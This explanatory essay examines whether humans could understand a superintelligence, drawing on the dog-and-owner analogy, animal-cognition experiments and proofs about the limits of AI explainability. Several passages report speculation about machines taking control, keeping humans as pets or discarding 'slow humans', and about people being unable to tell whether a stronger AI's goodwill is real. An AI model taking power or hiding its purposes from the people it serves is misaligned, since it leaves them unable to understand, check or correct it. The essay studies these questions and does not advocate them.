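# The dog-and-owner analogy: can humans understand what a superintelligence is doing?

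## Where the comparison comes from and what it claims

The dog-and-owner analogy compares humans living beside very capable machines in the future to dogs living beside people today. A dog may live well with its owner and read the owner's moods closely, yet it has no idea what a mortgage is or why the owner leaves the house five mornings a week. People who use the analogy suggest that humans could likewise be unable to work out what the machines around them are doing, though perhaps well looked after. Writers, scientists and company founders have used it since the nineteenth century, usually in passing and without spelling out the argument behind it.

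Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book that warns against building one, gave a slightly stricter definition in one of the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*: AI "smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task". Both definitions of superintelligence describe how well a system performs and leave open whether people could follow how it does so, so the dog comparison needs a separate argument. Today's most capable general systems are language models, which produce text and can act through software. A language model is a neural network, a program that runs on billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on text,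 and then often by trial and reward. In late 2026 the strongest language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations.

### Horses, dogs and steam engines

The comparison is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius. He applied evolutionary thinking to levers, clocks and steam engines, and predicted that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought this might suit people rather well. He reasoned that machines would treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring, much as people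 need their livestock. He allowed that this dependence might end if machines ever learned to reproduce by themselves, and he closed the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

Butler writes almost nothing about understanding in the letter. His machines surpass people in power and self-control, and he worries about rank and servitude. He returns to the horse and the dog in his later novel *Erewhon*, where he attributes the hopeful version of the comparison to people who "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future".

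By 1970 the comparison was being applied to computers. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported for *Life* magazine on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and interviewed Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Several of his colleagues said fifteen, and both forecasts failed. He thought such a machine would then educate itself until its powers were incalculable. Once computers had control, people would survive only as long as the machines tolerated them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Unlike Butler's machines, these would not need humans, so people had less reason to hope to be kept as pets and would have to depend on luck.

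The same article contains an early form of the worry that people won't understand what advanced machines are doing. Minsky's group expected computers to design more complex computers, which would then design others. Darrach wrote that people already had trouble monitoring the larger machines, and that future ones "may be far too complex to keep track of".

### What Shannon said

The best-known version comes from Claude Shannon (1916–2001), the American mathematician who founded information theory, the mathematics of measuring information and sending it reliably. It usually circulates as a single sentence. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, which describes the remark as a warning in its headline, quotes him as visualising a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and adding that he is "rooting for the machines".

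Shannon made both remarks in an interview for *Omni* magazine, but separately and in the opposite order. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon did not, and said, "I am rooting for machines. I have always been on the machines' side." They went on to discuss whether machines would replace people (he didn't know, though he thought they might do almost everything better within a century or so) and whether any basic distinction separates man from machine. Liversidge then asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. Chips were getting smaller and faster, he saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could visualise a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

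So he was cheering for chess programs, and the dogs came up in a conversation about friendship. Joining the two remarks in reverse order makes him seem to welcome the demotion of his own species. He might have agreed with that, since he had long been on the machines' side, but he didn't say it, and nothing in the exchange reads as a warning.

Shannon died on 24 February 2001. On 1 March, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded a newsgroup post that already ran the two remarks together and left out the chess question. The surviving reprint of the interview differs slightly from the magazine's text, but the wording in Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon*, apparently from *Omni* itself, also gives the remarks as answers to different questions, unlike the popular version.

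Horgan interviewed Shannon in November 1989, two years after the *Omni* interview, and describes the conversation in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*. Shannon found it plausible that "in a few decades machines will be beyond humans". He did not worry about the takeover that people now associate with his name, because "so long as we build them, they won't take over". That condition looks like the weak point, since Minsky's group had expected it to stop holding once computers began designing computers. Still, people who quote his remark about dogs as a prophecy that machines will rule people leave out his belief that they would not.

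### Family pets, Labradors and house cats

Technology founders took up the comparison in 2015. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first raised it as one of several possibilities. In *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*, Entis reported that Wozniak asked that March whether humans would be the gods, "the family pets", or "ants that get stepped on". Wozniak was pessimistic at the time, saying that computers would eventually think faster than people and would get rid of "the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently.

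By June, Steve Wozniak had changed his mind. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that he told a technology forum in Austin, Texas, that machines would probably treat humans much as humans treat dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans". He argued that machines clever enough to be in charge would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans, and that it would take hundreds of years in any case. *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) recounts his joke that he now fed his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others". Within three months, he had used the dog comparison first to express fear and then to reassure, having changed his guess about the machines' character but hardly changed his estimate of their power.

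Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, presented living like a pet as the good outcome for humans. In *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, a StarTalk radio episode from March 2015, he described a digital superintelligence that could reprogram itself to become smarter, and said that humans would then be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". The conversation also covered machines that might keep docile humans and get rid of violent ones. Snyder left out "if we're lucky" when summarising the episode, and wrote that Musk warned that robots will treat people like "pet Labradors".

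At the Code Conference in California in 2016, Musk used a cat instead of a Labrador in the comparison. He said that even in the benign case, humans would be so far below the AI in intelligence that they would be a pet, "like a house cat", as The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* worded it. Outlets transcribed him differently, and Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions* (2016) also quotes him as saying "I don't love the idea of being a house cat". Business Insider's *Elon Musk calls for brain computers to avoid becoming pets to AI* reported that his solution was to add a digital layer to the brain.

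### Treatment and comprehension

People use the analogy to make two claims. The treatment claim is that humans would depend on the goodwill of something stronger than they are. The comprehension claim is that humans could not understand what the stronger party was doing or why. Butler, Minsky, Wozniak and Musk were talking mainly about treatment, meaning who feeds whom and who lives only because the other allows it.

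Humans might be unable to understand a superintelligence, and they might depend on its goodwill, but either claim could be true without the other. A prisoner can understand the guards and still depend on them for food. A club chess player cannot follow much of what a top chess program does, but is in no danger from it. Proof that a superintelligence would be kind would therefore not show that humans could understand it, and one they could understand might still be cruel. But someone who cannot follow what a stronger party is doing will also have trouble telling whether its goodwill is real, or noticing when it ends. A dog in the back seat of a car, for example, cannot tell whether its owner is taking it to the vet or to a shelter.

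More recent speakers have focused on comprehension. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy prefers to compare people to squirrels. When an interviewer asked him how AI would destroy humanity, he replied that he could only describe how he himself would do it. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, he said that squirrels have no concept of guns or traps, which are "outside of their world model", and that people are no better placed to describe the methods of a superintelligence. The podcast host Steven Bartlett, in conversation with Yampolskiy, made the point with a dog trying to predict human behaviour. Yampolskiy's argument to Bartlett, as summarised in Shortform's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), is that a person who could accurately predict what a superintelligent system would do would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent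 than any person.

Yampolskiy's argument is neat, but it concerns predicting actions before they happen, and the claim about comprehension needs more than that. A spectator can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can often see the point of one afterwards, especially with a commentator's help. For the dog comparison to hold, humans would have to remain lost even after an explanation.

### The comprehension claim as an argument

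Set out in steps, with three premises and a conclusion, the claim looks like this:

1. Dogs cannot grasp most of what their owners do.
2. The cause is a gap in intelligence between dogs and people.
3. A gap as large or larger would separate humans from a superintelligence.
4. So humans could not grasp most of what a superintelligence does.

Premise 1 is less certain than it sounds because "grasp" is a vague word. A dog that fetches its lead when the owner reaches for a coat understands something about what the owner is doing. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, and other causes are possible, since dogs also lack language, schooling and any part in human institutions. If dogs fail to understand because they lack language, then humans, who have it, are not in the dog's position, however far ahead a machine may get. "What it means to understand another mind, tested on dogs" examines both premises.

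Musk supported premise 3 at the Code Conference by saying that at "any rate of advancement" people would fall far behind. Shannon pointed to faster chips, and Wozniak to faster thinking. These are decent reasons to expect a large gap in performance, but speed alone need not prevent understanding, since a slow reader can finish a fast writer's book. Premise 3 requires a gap of the same kind as the one between dog and owner, and none of the three argued for that. "Whether some reasoning lies beyond any human" tests premise 3 in general, and "Concepts that humans do not have" tests it for a machine that thinks in terms people lack. "Brain-computer interfaces and the bandwidth argument" discusses the proposal to shrink the gap by altering humans.

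The argument also assumes that a gap of a given size has the same effect wherever it falls on the scale. It may not. If there is a threshold of general reasoning that people have crossed and dogs have not, a gap above the threshold might do much less damage than one across it, a possibility also discussed in "Whether some reasoning lies beyond any human". Humans would also have kinds of help that no dog has. A dog cannot check its owner's arithmetic, cross-examine the owner, or look inside the owner's head. "Knowing that a result is right without knowing why", "How a weaker judge can question a stronger mind" and "Interpretability: reading what a model writes and computes" cover how far such help weakens the conclusion or makes it easier to live with. "Relying on a mind whose reasons cannot be followed" discusses how humans would be treated if the conclusion is true, including whether a dog's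 life would be a good one.

The choice of animal matters more than people who make the comparison tend to acknowledge. People have no relationship with an ant. Nobody keeps it or means it harm, and it dies because someone steps on it while walking somewhere. Gorillas are close relatives of humans, so a fairly small biological difference has produced an enormous difference in power, which supports premise 3. The survival of wild gorillas also depends on decisions about land that people make for other reasons. The comparison with a child is the hopeful one, because the gap closes with time and the parents usually want it to. A child who cannot see the point of a vaccination at four can have it explained at fourteen.

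## What it means to understand another mind, tested on dogs

The dog argument starts from the premise that dogs cannot grasp most of what their owners do. "Grasp" could mean any of four things, and dogs are much better at some than others.

Predicting an agent means being right about what it will do. Recognising its goal means knowing what it is trying to achieve. Following its reasons means seeing why an action makes sense given what the agent wants and believes, well enough to work out what it would do if the facts were different. Having the concepts means being able to form the ideas the agent would use to state those reasons, such as debt or infection.

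In ordinary life, a person can have some of these abilities without the others. A woman may know to the minute when her neighbour leaves the house but have no idea where he goes. A child watching a locksmith can see that he wants the door open, but not why he files one notch of the key and leaves the next alone. A man may have every concept he needs to understand a friend's refusal to sign a contract and still be baffled by it until someone tells him, in one sentence, about a particular clause. If he lacked the concept of a contract, that sentence wouldn't help until someone taught him what a contract is, and he would have to be capable of learning it.

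Comprehension means following a mind's reasons well enough to apply them to a new case, which also requires having the concepts those reasons use. Access means being able to observe a mind's reasoning or internal states, whether or not one can make sense of them. If an engineer gave a dog a perfect scan of its owner's brain, showing every cell's activity in a form suited to the dog's senses, the dog would have complete access but would learn nothing about mortgages. Comprehension is also possible without access. People routinely follow each other's reasons without seeing inside each other's brains, mostly because they can talk.

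### Expecting the result without knowing the moves

Yampolskiy's argument, that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence would have to be as intelligent as it is, applies to its individual actions but not to where they lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Soares wrote the book against building superintelligence, explains the difference in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He asks what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict either man's next move, and for both he would guess whatever move looks best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win, and that belief could turn out false.

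His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot tell which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. To be confident, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets, but he doesn't need to know the streets himself.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an essay named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, makes the point more exactly with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so a weaker player has to be unsure of them. Suppose she assigns a probability to each legal move, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. Her forecast for any single turn is the same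 for both machines, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, she suspects that it has found something good. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she takes it for a blunder and expects to win sooner. Because she knows Deep Blue is trying to win, she can predict something about the game that her move-by-move forecasts leave out.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One wrote that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but everybody knows that it ends up in the hole. Another pointed to the thermostat, which will keep a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The pinball is a poor parallel because a ball whose hole is blocked comes to rest somewhere else, while a driver who finds the road closed takes another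 route to the same destination. The thermostat is a good one, and it supports the case that humans can understand stronger minds. If a goal and enough competence make even a thermostat's results predictable, an observer does not have to match a system's intelligence to know roughly what outcome it will produce.

These predictions all depend on knowing the agent's goal. The rules of chess set Kasparov's goal and confine him to moves on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's options in the game can still be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board. An agent acting in the wider world has no such rules to fix its goal or limit its actions. A passenger who is wrong about where the driver wants to go will confidently predict the wrong destination. Prediction therefore depends largely on whether a weaker mind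 can recognise a stronger one's goals, a problem dogs have faced for thousands of years.

### Following a pointing hand

Dogs' response to pointing is one of the most studied parts of how they understand people. In the usual test, an experimenter hides food under one of two cups, points at the right one and lets the dog choose. A dog that guesses will be right half the time. A dog could pass because it understands that the person is telling it something, or because it has found food by following hands before.

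The largest attempt to separate these explanations is *ManyDogs 1* (2023), in which teams at 20 sites in eight countries tested 704 dogs and analysed the 455 that completed the procedure without errors. Each dog had eight trials in which the experimenter looked at it and called its name before pointing, and eight in which she looked at the floor and cleared her throat instead. Espinosa, Hare and colleagues (2024) reason in *Data from ManyDogs 1* that dogs that take pointing as communication should follow it more readily when someone addresses them, while dogs that have merely learned to associate pointing limbs with rewards should follow it either way. The dogs chose correctly 53% of the time when addressed and 52% when not. Both scores were just above chance, and the difference between them was not significant. An earlier pilot with 61 dogs in Vienna had found a real difference, 60% against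 53%, which the larger study failed to reproduce. At 12 of the 20 sites, the dogs' handlers kept their eyes open when they should have closed them, which would have helped the dogs if it had any effect.

The gesture, a two-second point across the body by someone kneeling, may explain much of these low scores. Dogs did better in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (2026), averaging between 59% in Vanuatu and 76% in Germany on a pointing test in five countries. For *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* (2025), Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues in Vienna fitted 20 pet dogs with goggles that recorded where they looked. The dogs chose correctly 72% of the time when the experimenter both pointed and looked at the bowl, 64% when she only pointed, and 50% when she pretended to throw a ball towards it. The fake throw drew their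 eyes to the correct side about as well as pointing did, but not to the bowl itself, so dogs do more than follow a moving arm.

Dogs may still be taking pointing as an order. In an experiment that Völter and colleagues describe, researchers pointed at one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions, and the dogs tended to choose the place that had been pointed at over the toy. Dogs also sometimes go where a person points even after watching the food go somewhere else. But Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, found that dogs searched for longer when someone had pointed than when nobody had, as if they expected to find something there. Dogs are also less likely to follow a person's arm when it happens to point at a cup while she checks her watch. The evidence suggests that dogs are somewhat sensitive to whether a person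 means to communicate. It leaves open whether they have any idea why the person is communicating, and a dog that treats pointing as an order can do the right thing without knowing why.

The comparison with chimpanzees bears on the analogy's second premise, that a gap in intelligence explains what dogs fail to grasp. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, asked 32 dogs and 20 chimpanzees to fetch whichever of two objects the experimenter pointed at from over two metres away. Out of 16 trials, the dogs averaged 11.2 correct and the chimpanzees 8.2, where guessing would give 8. The chimpanzees were willing to take part, handing over an object in 96% of trials. They are also among the animals closest to humans in mental ability, so if understanding people depended only on intelligence,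 they should have outscored the dogs.

Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, thought the comparison was unfair. They noted that 41 of the 73 dogs recruited had dropped out, compared with 3 of 23 chimpanzees, which left an unusually keen group of dogs, though Kirchhofer and colleagues had also selected their chimpanzees for willingness to fetch. In Hopkins and Russell's own test, 35 chimpanzees had to put a rock into whichever of two tubes the experimenter pointed at. They got 66% right in the first session, and the 30 that went on to a three-tube version got 71%.

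*Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* offers a simpler explanation. The experimenter's finger was only 5 to 10 centimetres from the tube, so the apes may have used the tube nearest the hand. An older experiment, described in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, makes that plausible. Researchers trained seven chimpanzees until they followed pointing very accurately, then pointed at the correct box while sitting closer to the wrong one. All seven chimpanzees chose the wrong box, while three-year-old children did not make this mistake.

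Comparing dogs with wolves, their nearest relatives, strengthens the case against a simple intelligence explanation. According to Kirchhofer and colleagues, wolves follow pointing poorly unless specially trained. Gácsi, Győri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, observed that wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more with their handler, and that wolf pups bit her more. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites studies in which dogs looked to people more than wolves did, even wolves that had grown up with much more human contact. Researchers disagree about the cause of these differences, but none of the following explanations requires dogs to be cleverer than wolves. Kirchhofer and colleagues credit selection during domestication, while *Tracking the evolutionary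 origins of dog-human cooperation* argues that wolves were already attentive and tolerant towards each other and that dogs built on this. Upbringing matters too, since dogs with little exposure to people, such as those in shelters, do worse than pets.

### Telling "won't" from "can't"

Pointing is a signal aimed at the dog. A harder test is whether dogs can infer a person's goal from an action when the outcome is the same whatever the goal. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, tested 51 pet dogs with a method that others had used on infants and chimpanzees. An experimenter sat behind a transparent partition and fed the dog through a gap, then stopped in one of three ways. She pulled the food back with a "ha-ha!", she dropped it with an "oops!", or, after a colleague had closed the gap, she tried to pass the food through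 and said "oh!". Each time the food ended up on the floor on her side, and the dog could walk round the partition to get it.

The researchers predicted that a dog would hesitate if it understood that the experimenter was withholding the food on purpose, but would go and get the food meant for it if it saw an accident. The dogs behaved that way. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time was in the teasing condition, 32% in the clumsy one and 25% in the blocked one.

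Schünemann and colleagues list several ways a dog could do this without any notion of intention. The three exclamations sounded different, and the teasing one may have come across as a command. The experimenter knew the hypothesis and could have given cues unintentionally. Pet dogs also have many chances to learn that food someone snatches away is forbidden and food someone drops is theirs. The researchers reply that the hand movements were nearly the same in the teasing and blocked conditions, so movement alone cannot explain the difference, and that dogs with different histories should have varied more if they were only applying learned rules. The first reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out that the dogs were responding to the experimenter's voice.

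*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up in Vienna, removed the voice as a cue. An experimenter in a face mask silently teased dogs with food, fumbled it, or pushed it against a blocked hole. A fence kept the dogs from walking round to the food, so this time a dog that recognised goodwill should stay close and wait. The first 48 dogs spent more time away from her when she teased than when she fumbled, and a second group of 48 did the same. But in the blocked condition, which should also have looked like goodwill, the first group left the spot more than in either of the others, often to try the wire fence at the side. Those dogs may have been judging whether food was likely to come through the hole, which doesn't require thinking about anyone's intentions.

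With the second group, one woman did all the teasing and another all the fumbling. Afterwards the dogs could approach either woman, and 47% went to the clumsy one first, no better than chance. They also didn't follow her pointing more often than the teaser's. If the dogs had concluded that one woman wanted to feed them and the other didn't, that conclusion didn't last beyond the sessions. Völter and colleagues suggest that the sessions may have been too short, or that some dogs approached the teaser to appease her. They claim only that dogs act "as if" they understood certain intentions.

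Other evidence also suggests that dogs recognise goals. In *Do Domestic Dogs Understand Human Actions as Goal-Directed?*, Marshall-Pescini, Ceretta and Prato-Previde (2014) let dogs watch a person repeatedly approach one of two objects, then swapped the objects' positions. *Unwilling or unable?* reports that the dogs looked longer when the person approached the other object than when she took a new path to the original one, and that they showed no such pattern when a black box moved instead of a person. Together, these experiments make it reasonable to think that dogs recognise some goals, provided the goal is near at hand.

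That proviso comes from a distinction Schünemann and colleagues borrow from philosophy. An intention-in-action guides what someone is doing now, such as walking the dog, while a prior intention concerns the future, such as planning to walk the dog tomorrow. Their experiment tests only intentions-in-action, and they note that some researchers doubt whether animals form prior intentions themselves, let alone attribute them to others.

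Evidence that dogs understand the reasons behind others' actions is even weaker. In one experiment that Schünemann and colleagues discuss, dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw. The watchers copied the paw movement when the demonstrator's mouth was free, but used their mouths when it was carrying a ball. They seemed to have understood that the other dog used its paw only because its mouth was full, but later work suggested that the ball had distracted them and they hadn't noticed the paw.

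### Names for toys

Word learning comes closest to a test of concepts, because people state most of their reasons in words. The best-known case is Chaser, a border collie whose owner, the psychologist John Pilley, taught her the names of more than a thousand toys over about three years. Pilley and his colleague Alliston Reid showed in 2011 that she could correctly take, paw or nose named toys when the actions and names were combined at random. This is evidence that she did not treat each name as just a command to fetch one particular toy.

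Few dogs can do anything similar. Researchers call those that can "gifted word learners," and *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs* specifies that "word" means only a spoken label for an object. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* reports that ordinary dogs do not learn such labels even after months of intensive training, although one group that failed to learn labels over four months did learn commands for actions. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, all seven dogs that learned names were border collies, and six of them already knew some names before the study. Another 18 border collies in the study showed no sign of learning any.

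The gifted dogs learn quickly and have good memories. In *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021), six dogs had a week to learn the names of 12 new toys, and they typically succeeded. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them* (Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza, 2024), five dogs still remembered between three and nine of the 12 labels they had learned two years earlier. These samples are small, though most earlier studies had only one or two dogs, according to *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*.

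A toy's name refers to something a dog can see, smell and carry. But to understand what a debt is, a dog would have to connect a past event with a future obligation between two people, and learning the names of a thousand more toys would not help it do that. Chaser's large stock of labels was a remarkable achievement, but more labels are not what dogs would most need to follow their owners' reasons.

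### A suitcase, a vet and a bill

Suppose a woman is flying abroad on Saturday. The kennel where her dog will stay accepts only vaccinated animals, and the dog's vaccination has lapsed. On Friday she packs a suitcase, drives the dog to the vet and pays the bill.

The dog may predict a lot of this. If suitcases have come before absences, it can expect the woman to leave when it sees one, and it may recognise the route to the clinic or the smell of the car park well before it reaches the door. These expectations come from past pairings, so they fail when the pairing no longer holds. If the woman cancelled her flight but left the suitcase in the hall, the dog would presumably keep moping.

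The dog can probably also read some of its owner's goals, such as wanting it to get in the car or hold still at the clinic. If she accidentally steps on its paw, it may well treat that differently from a slap. It has trouble understanding why she taps a card on a machine at the counter, because nothing a dog cares about moves. It might notice that they always leave afterwards.

The dog doesn't understand the reasons. It is getting the injection because the kennel requires it, and the woman needs the kennel because she is going on a trip. Someone who followed this would know that if the kennel dropped its rule, the woman might skip Friday's visit, and that if her sister offered to look after the dog, she wouldn't need the kennel. No experiment has come close to showing that dogs can link one day's errand to another day's plan in this way. The dog also lacks the concepts of immunity, money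 and a kennel's conditions of entry, so an explanation wouldn't help it. Nor would a perfect recording of the woman's thoughts that morning, even though it would contain the whole explanation.

The dog is in one respect like Yudkowsky on the way to the airport. If it has learned that outings with this woman generally end well, it can expect to come home safe without understanding any of the day's steps, and it will usually be right. But it has inferred her goodwill from how past trips turned out, and it can't learn from those trips about a plan she made this week.

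### Where this leaves the first two premises

The first premise is true if "grasp" means following reasons or having the concepts, and false if it means prediction. It is half true if "grasp" means recognising goals, since dogs seem to recognise immediate goals but nobody has shown that they recognise longer plans. A narrower premise seems secure, that dogs cannot follow the reasons for most of what their owners do, because so much of what people do in a day serves a later purpose.

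The second premise has much less support. Chimpanzees do no better than dogs at following a distant pointing gesture and may do worse, wolves need special training to do it, and a dog's upbringing affects how well it does. Most border collies never learn the name of a toy, but a few learn dozens. Differences in attention, temperament, experience and some narrow talent explain much of this variation. They don't explain dogs' largest failure, which is their inability to grasp the concepts behind a vet's bill. A gap in general intelligence may well be the cause, but dogs also lack a language in which anyone could teach them what a bill is, and studying dogs alone can't separate the two explanations. A person who had never heard of money or vaccines would be just as lost at the counter, but could ask for an explanation.

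Even if a superintelligence were to people as people are to dogs, people would still understand some of what it was doing. They would learn its routines and could often tell what it was trying to do at that moment. They would have much more trouble telling what longer-term purpose an action served.

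## Whether some reasoning lies beyond any human

The dog comparison holds only if a superintelligence would have reasons that no human could follow, even with a good teacher and unlimited time. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that it would. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, argues that no such reasons can exist. Both start from the theory of computation.

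### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy calls his claims unexplainability and incomprehensibility. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions of an intelligent system, nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. Read literally, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, but he bases unexplainability on how much an accurate explanation has to contain and incomprehensibility on the limits of what a human can take in.

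His example of unexplainability is a neural network that takes in a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and returns a yes or a no. The bank could give the applicant all hundred facts and the network's weights, which determine how much each fact counts, but the applicant would learn very little from them. Or it could name the two facts that counted most. The applicant could understand that explanation, but the other 98 facts also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different. Larger networks have billions of weights, which makes the choice between accuracy and clarity harder.

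Yampolskiy then treats explanation as compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. That resembles lossless compression, such as zipping a file so that every character can be restored later. No lossless method can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

### Why some strings have no shorter version

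There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strings of ten bits, where each bit is a zero or a one. There are only 1,023 shorter strings: one empty string, two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on up to 512 of nine bits. A method that compressed every ten-bit string without loss would have to give each one its own shorter string as a code. If two shared a code, nobody could tell which original to restore. Because there are only 1,023 possible codes for 1,024 strings, at least one ten-bit string has no shorter code.

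The same counting shows that few strings can be shortened by much. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ codes of 990 bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by at least ten bits.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies this kind of reasoning to explanations. He measures a system's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour (its Kolmogorov complexity), and treats an explanation as a simpler system that imitates the original. He proves that any significantly simpler explanation must give a different answer from the original system for some input. If the two matched on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity, so the explanation would not be simpler.

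In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the probability of each of the system's outputs as precisely as they liked. They show that the length of such an explanation, plus the average surprisal of the right answers (which is higher when the system gives them lower probability), must be at least the average complexity of those answers given the questions, apart from some small terms.

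Suppose that specifying the right image for a prompt takes 50 million bits on average, and that an image generator's predictions leave 30 million of them unaccounted for. A completely faithful explanation of the generator would then need at least about 20 million bits, or about 400,000 words of ordinary text. If the generator improved until only 20 million bits were unaccounted for, the minimum would rise to 30 million. A faithful explanation therefore has to get longer as the system performs better in a complex environment.

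The inequality is much less demanding for short answers. Specifying an answer never takes many more bits than the answer contains, so for any single one-page answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a page. A one-page explanation may not exist, but this argument cannot rule one out.

### What the counting leaves open

The counting argument shows that some strings can't be compressed, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. One short sentence can describe a million alternating zeros and ones, and a short program can print the first million digits of pi, even though they look patternless. The strings that can't be compressed are mostly the kind that a fair coin would produce, and a system that decided things by tossing coins would make poor decisions. A capable system does well because it has learned regularities in the world, and regularities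 make compression possible.

Deutsch made a similar point in his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*. A physicist doesn't need to read a library of recorded planetary positions, because understanding depends on "having the right concepts, explanations and theories" rather than on knowing a lot of facts. General relativity covers all those positions and infinitely many others. In the mortgage example, Yampolskiy assumes that an explanation has to be a list of inputs with some crossed out. But a good explanation often replaces the list with an idea that wasn't on it, such as "this household would run out of money if interest rates rose by two points".

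Some subjects, unlike planetary motion, have no known short theory. A doctor's knowledge, for example, consists of thousands of patterns that have exceptions. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, by Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, asks how far efficient methods for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics. If they mostly do, people might understand how a superintelligence works in general but could still fail to follow what it has learned about proteins or tax law.

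Yampolskiy considers a possible solution, an AI that makes only decisions it knows it can explain. He objects that such an AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, which could affect safety. He is right whenever the best decision has no understandable explanation, but counting strings cannot show how often that happens.

The demand for complete accuracy causes a different problem, because human decisions don't meet it either. Yampolskiy accepts this, noting that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, and that in experiments, patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres made up reasons for what they had done. He concludes that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex mind. A woman cannot give her sister a completely accurate account of why she turned down a job, since that would involve the state of billions of neurons, yet her sister may understand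 the decision perfectly well. Because explanations between equals also fall short of complete accuracy, this failure is not evidence of a gap like the one between a dog and its owner.

### Explanations accurate enough to act on

Suppose an explanation only has to be accurate enough to act on. Imagine that the bank's system simply adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. One applicant loses 60 points for a recent bankruptcy and a lack of income, and the other 98 facts could add at most 40 points in total. "We refused you because of the bankruptcy and the lack of income" is short and completely accurate about why the bank said no, because the other facts affected the score but could not have changed the decision.

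A second applicant is refused because about fifty small advantages and fifty small disadvantages add up to minus one. No two facts explain this refusal. The bank can truthfully say that many small things added up to a narrow miss, which is useful to the applicant, who might succeed in six months. But knowing this falls short of comprehension, because the applicant couldn't use it to work out whether a friend with a slightly different history would get the loan.

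Yampolskiy's claim still holds for decisions like the second one, where many factors matter and none dominates. Decisions made by real neural networks are even harder to explain, because the networks don't just add up points. The same fact may count in favour of one applicant and against another, depending on the other facts about each.

Rao shows that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the complexity of an explanation that is accurate everywhere rises exponentially with the number of inputs. An explanation that only has to be accurate around one case, such as a single applicant and others much like them, can be far simpler. Based on their own result, Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend giving up on complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

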